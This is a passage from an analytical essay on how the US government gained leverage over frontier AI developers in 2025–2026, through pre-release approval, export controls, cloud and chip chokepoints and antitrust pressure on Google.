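Ten days before the order against Anthropic, Trump had signed an executive order on testing the most capable models. Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) explains that the executive order told several agencies to decide which models count as frontier models, and to set up a voluntary framework for developers to submit them up to 30 days before release to trusted partners. The order states that it doesn't authorise compulsory licensing. An essay in Just Security argued on 8 June that the administration couldn't lawfully impose such licensing without a statute authorising it, and that courts would quickly stop an attempt. Four days later, the administration used an existing export statute to much the same effect as compulsory licensing.

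OpenAI limited a release without receiving any such letter. On 26 June, at officials' request, it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". OpenAI said it didn't think such a process should become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). In early July the administration approved a wide release.

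Critics on the left and right concluded that the framework was voluntary in name only. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) said events had confirmed its author's earlier warning of a preapproval regime. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, argued that what had happened to Anthropic served as a threat to every other developer, but conceded that the action against the company might have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

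The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but didn't publish it. Conner (2026) wrote in Lawfare in October, in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, that outsiders still didn't know which models it covered or who had been allowed to read it. Developers may not learn much more, because the government's assessments are classified, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication. Developers also have little ability to challenge a decision that their model is covered, according to the same publication.

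Requiring approval before release gives a government much broader power than a contract does, because every developer needs approval for every new model. The government can set the same condition for fifty developers with little more effort than for three, whereas in Besley and Prat's model, adding companies makes capture more expensive. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that conditions that begin with safety could later restrict what models may say. There is no public evidence that the administration has demanded such restrictions. A developer that wanted to refuse would lose sales every week it waited, and it couldn't count on public support if the demand were secret.

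A government can't withhold approval from a model that people already have. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) notes that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, and that export controls then work only at the right chokepoints.

### Farrell and Newman on chokepoints

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explained in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) how states gain power from networks that private companies built for business. Newcomers tend to connect to whoever already has the most connections, so a few hubs end up handling most of the traffic. A state with authority over a hub can use it in two ways.

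Farrell and Newman use the term "panopticon effect", after a prison designed so that a guard can watch every inmate, for a state's use of the hub to collect information about everyone who depends on it. They use "chokepoint effect" for when the state cuts people off from the hub. Their main example is SWIFT, a Belgian company whose messaging system most international banks use to arrange payments. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT's data to trace terrorists' money. In 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under American and European pressure, which made it very hard for Iran to receive payment for its oil.

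A state can make little use of a hub unless it has legal authority over it and agencies that can exercise that authority. Farrell and Newman contrast finance with the internet, where American agencies could collect enormous amounts of data from American companies but had few ready-made legal tools for shutting foreigners out. They also expect countries that fear a chokepoint to build ways around it, as China is doing by developing its own AI chips.

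### One chip designer and a few clouds

Nvidia is the obvious hub in the AI stack. American export controls on its chips have forced Chinese developers to train models on weaker, scarcer or smuggled hardware, so a state can use chips to influence the model layer of another country. Export controls give a state much less power over its own developers. Selling a chip to a data centre in Texas isn't an export, so the Commerce Department can't cut off an American developer by denying a licence. It could ask Nvidia to stop supplying the developer as a favour, and Nvidia would have a reason to agree because it needs licences to sell to China. But Nvidia would lose a good customer, and it would have to trust the government to keep its side of the bargain.

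Cloud companies are more useful for gathering information. They know who rents computing power and how much. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making American cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models. Amazon's call in June 2026 was a looser example of the panopticon effect because, as far as the public knows, Amazon found the flaw by testing Fable 5, without looking at Anthropic's private data. An Amazon spokesperson told Fox Business that governments often seek its advice on security risks because it is a leading cloud provider. If Amazon had owned Anthropic, its researchers would probably have reported the flaw to their colleagues first. Separate ownership therefore gave the government an extra source of information. This helps the public if the danger is real, but if it isn't, a government looking for a pretext can use the information.

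However, the main concessions of 2025 and 2026 came from the government dealing directly with Nvidia over its chips and Anthropic over its models, not from one layer of the industry putting pressure on another. Hegseth tried to put pressure on Anthropic through its cloud suppliers, but a court blocked his order. Vertical separation gave the government another way to put pressure on a developer, but dealing with the developer directly was faster and had already worked.

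### Levers over an integrated company

Google's own chips and data centres largely protect it from pressure through suppliers, but it still needs things from the state in nearly every layer.

| Lever | Developer that rents its hardware | Google |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approval or export licence for a new model | Strong | Strong |
| Pressure on Nvidia | Fairly strong, through its clouds | Weak |
| Pressure on cloud suppliers | Strong | Almost none |
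| Tariffs on chips made abroad | Indirect, through higher rents | Direct |
| Antitrust cases | Usually weak | Strong |

These ratings are judgements. The top row matters most, because a letter like the one Anthropic received could just as easily apply to a single Google model. Google also has foreign users and employees, and would find it hard to sort them by nationality.

Google is much more exposed on antitrust. In August 2024 a judge ruled that it had illegally monopolised internet search. The Justice Department asked the court to make Google sell its Chrome browser and its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic. In March 2025, under Trump, the department dropped the demand about AI stakes and asked instead for advance notice of future investments. In September the judge let Google keep Chrome but ordered it to share some search data with competitors. At a White House dinner two days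 later, Trump congratulated Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who thanked the administration for its constructive dialogue over the case.

This doesn't show that Google traded anything for lenient treatment, since a judge chose the remedies and the Justice Department appealed in early 2026 to seek tougher ones. But officials could offer Google leniency in that appeal, or in a separate case in which the department wants it to sell part of its advertising business, and that would be worth more to Google than any AI contract.

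An integrated company can also make such a trade without involving anyone else. If the government wanted to use Nvidia's need for licences against Anthropic, Nvidia would have to harm a customer, which could complain publicly or sue. At Google, one chief executive oversees search, advertising, chips and the Gemini models. He could concede to the government on a model to protect the advertising business, and outsiders might see only a change in a product.
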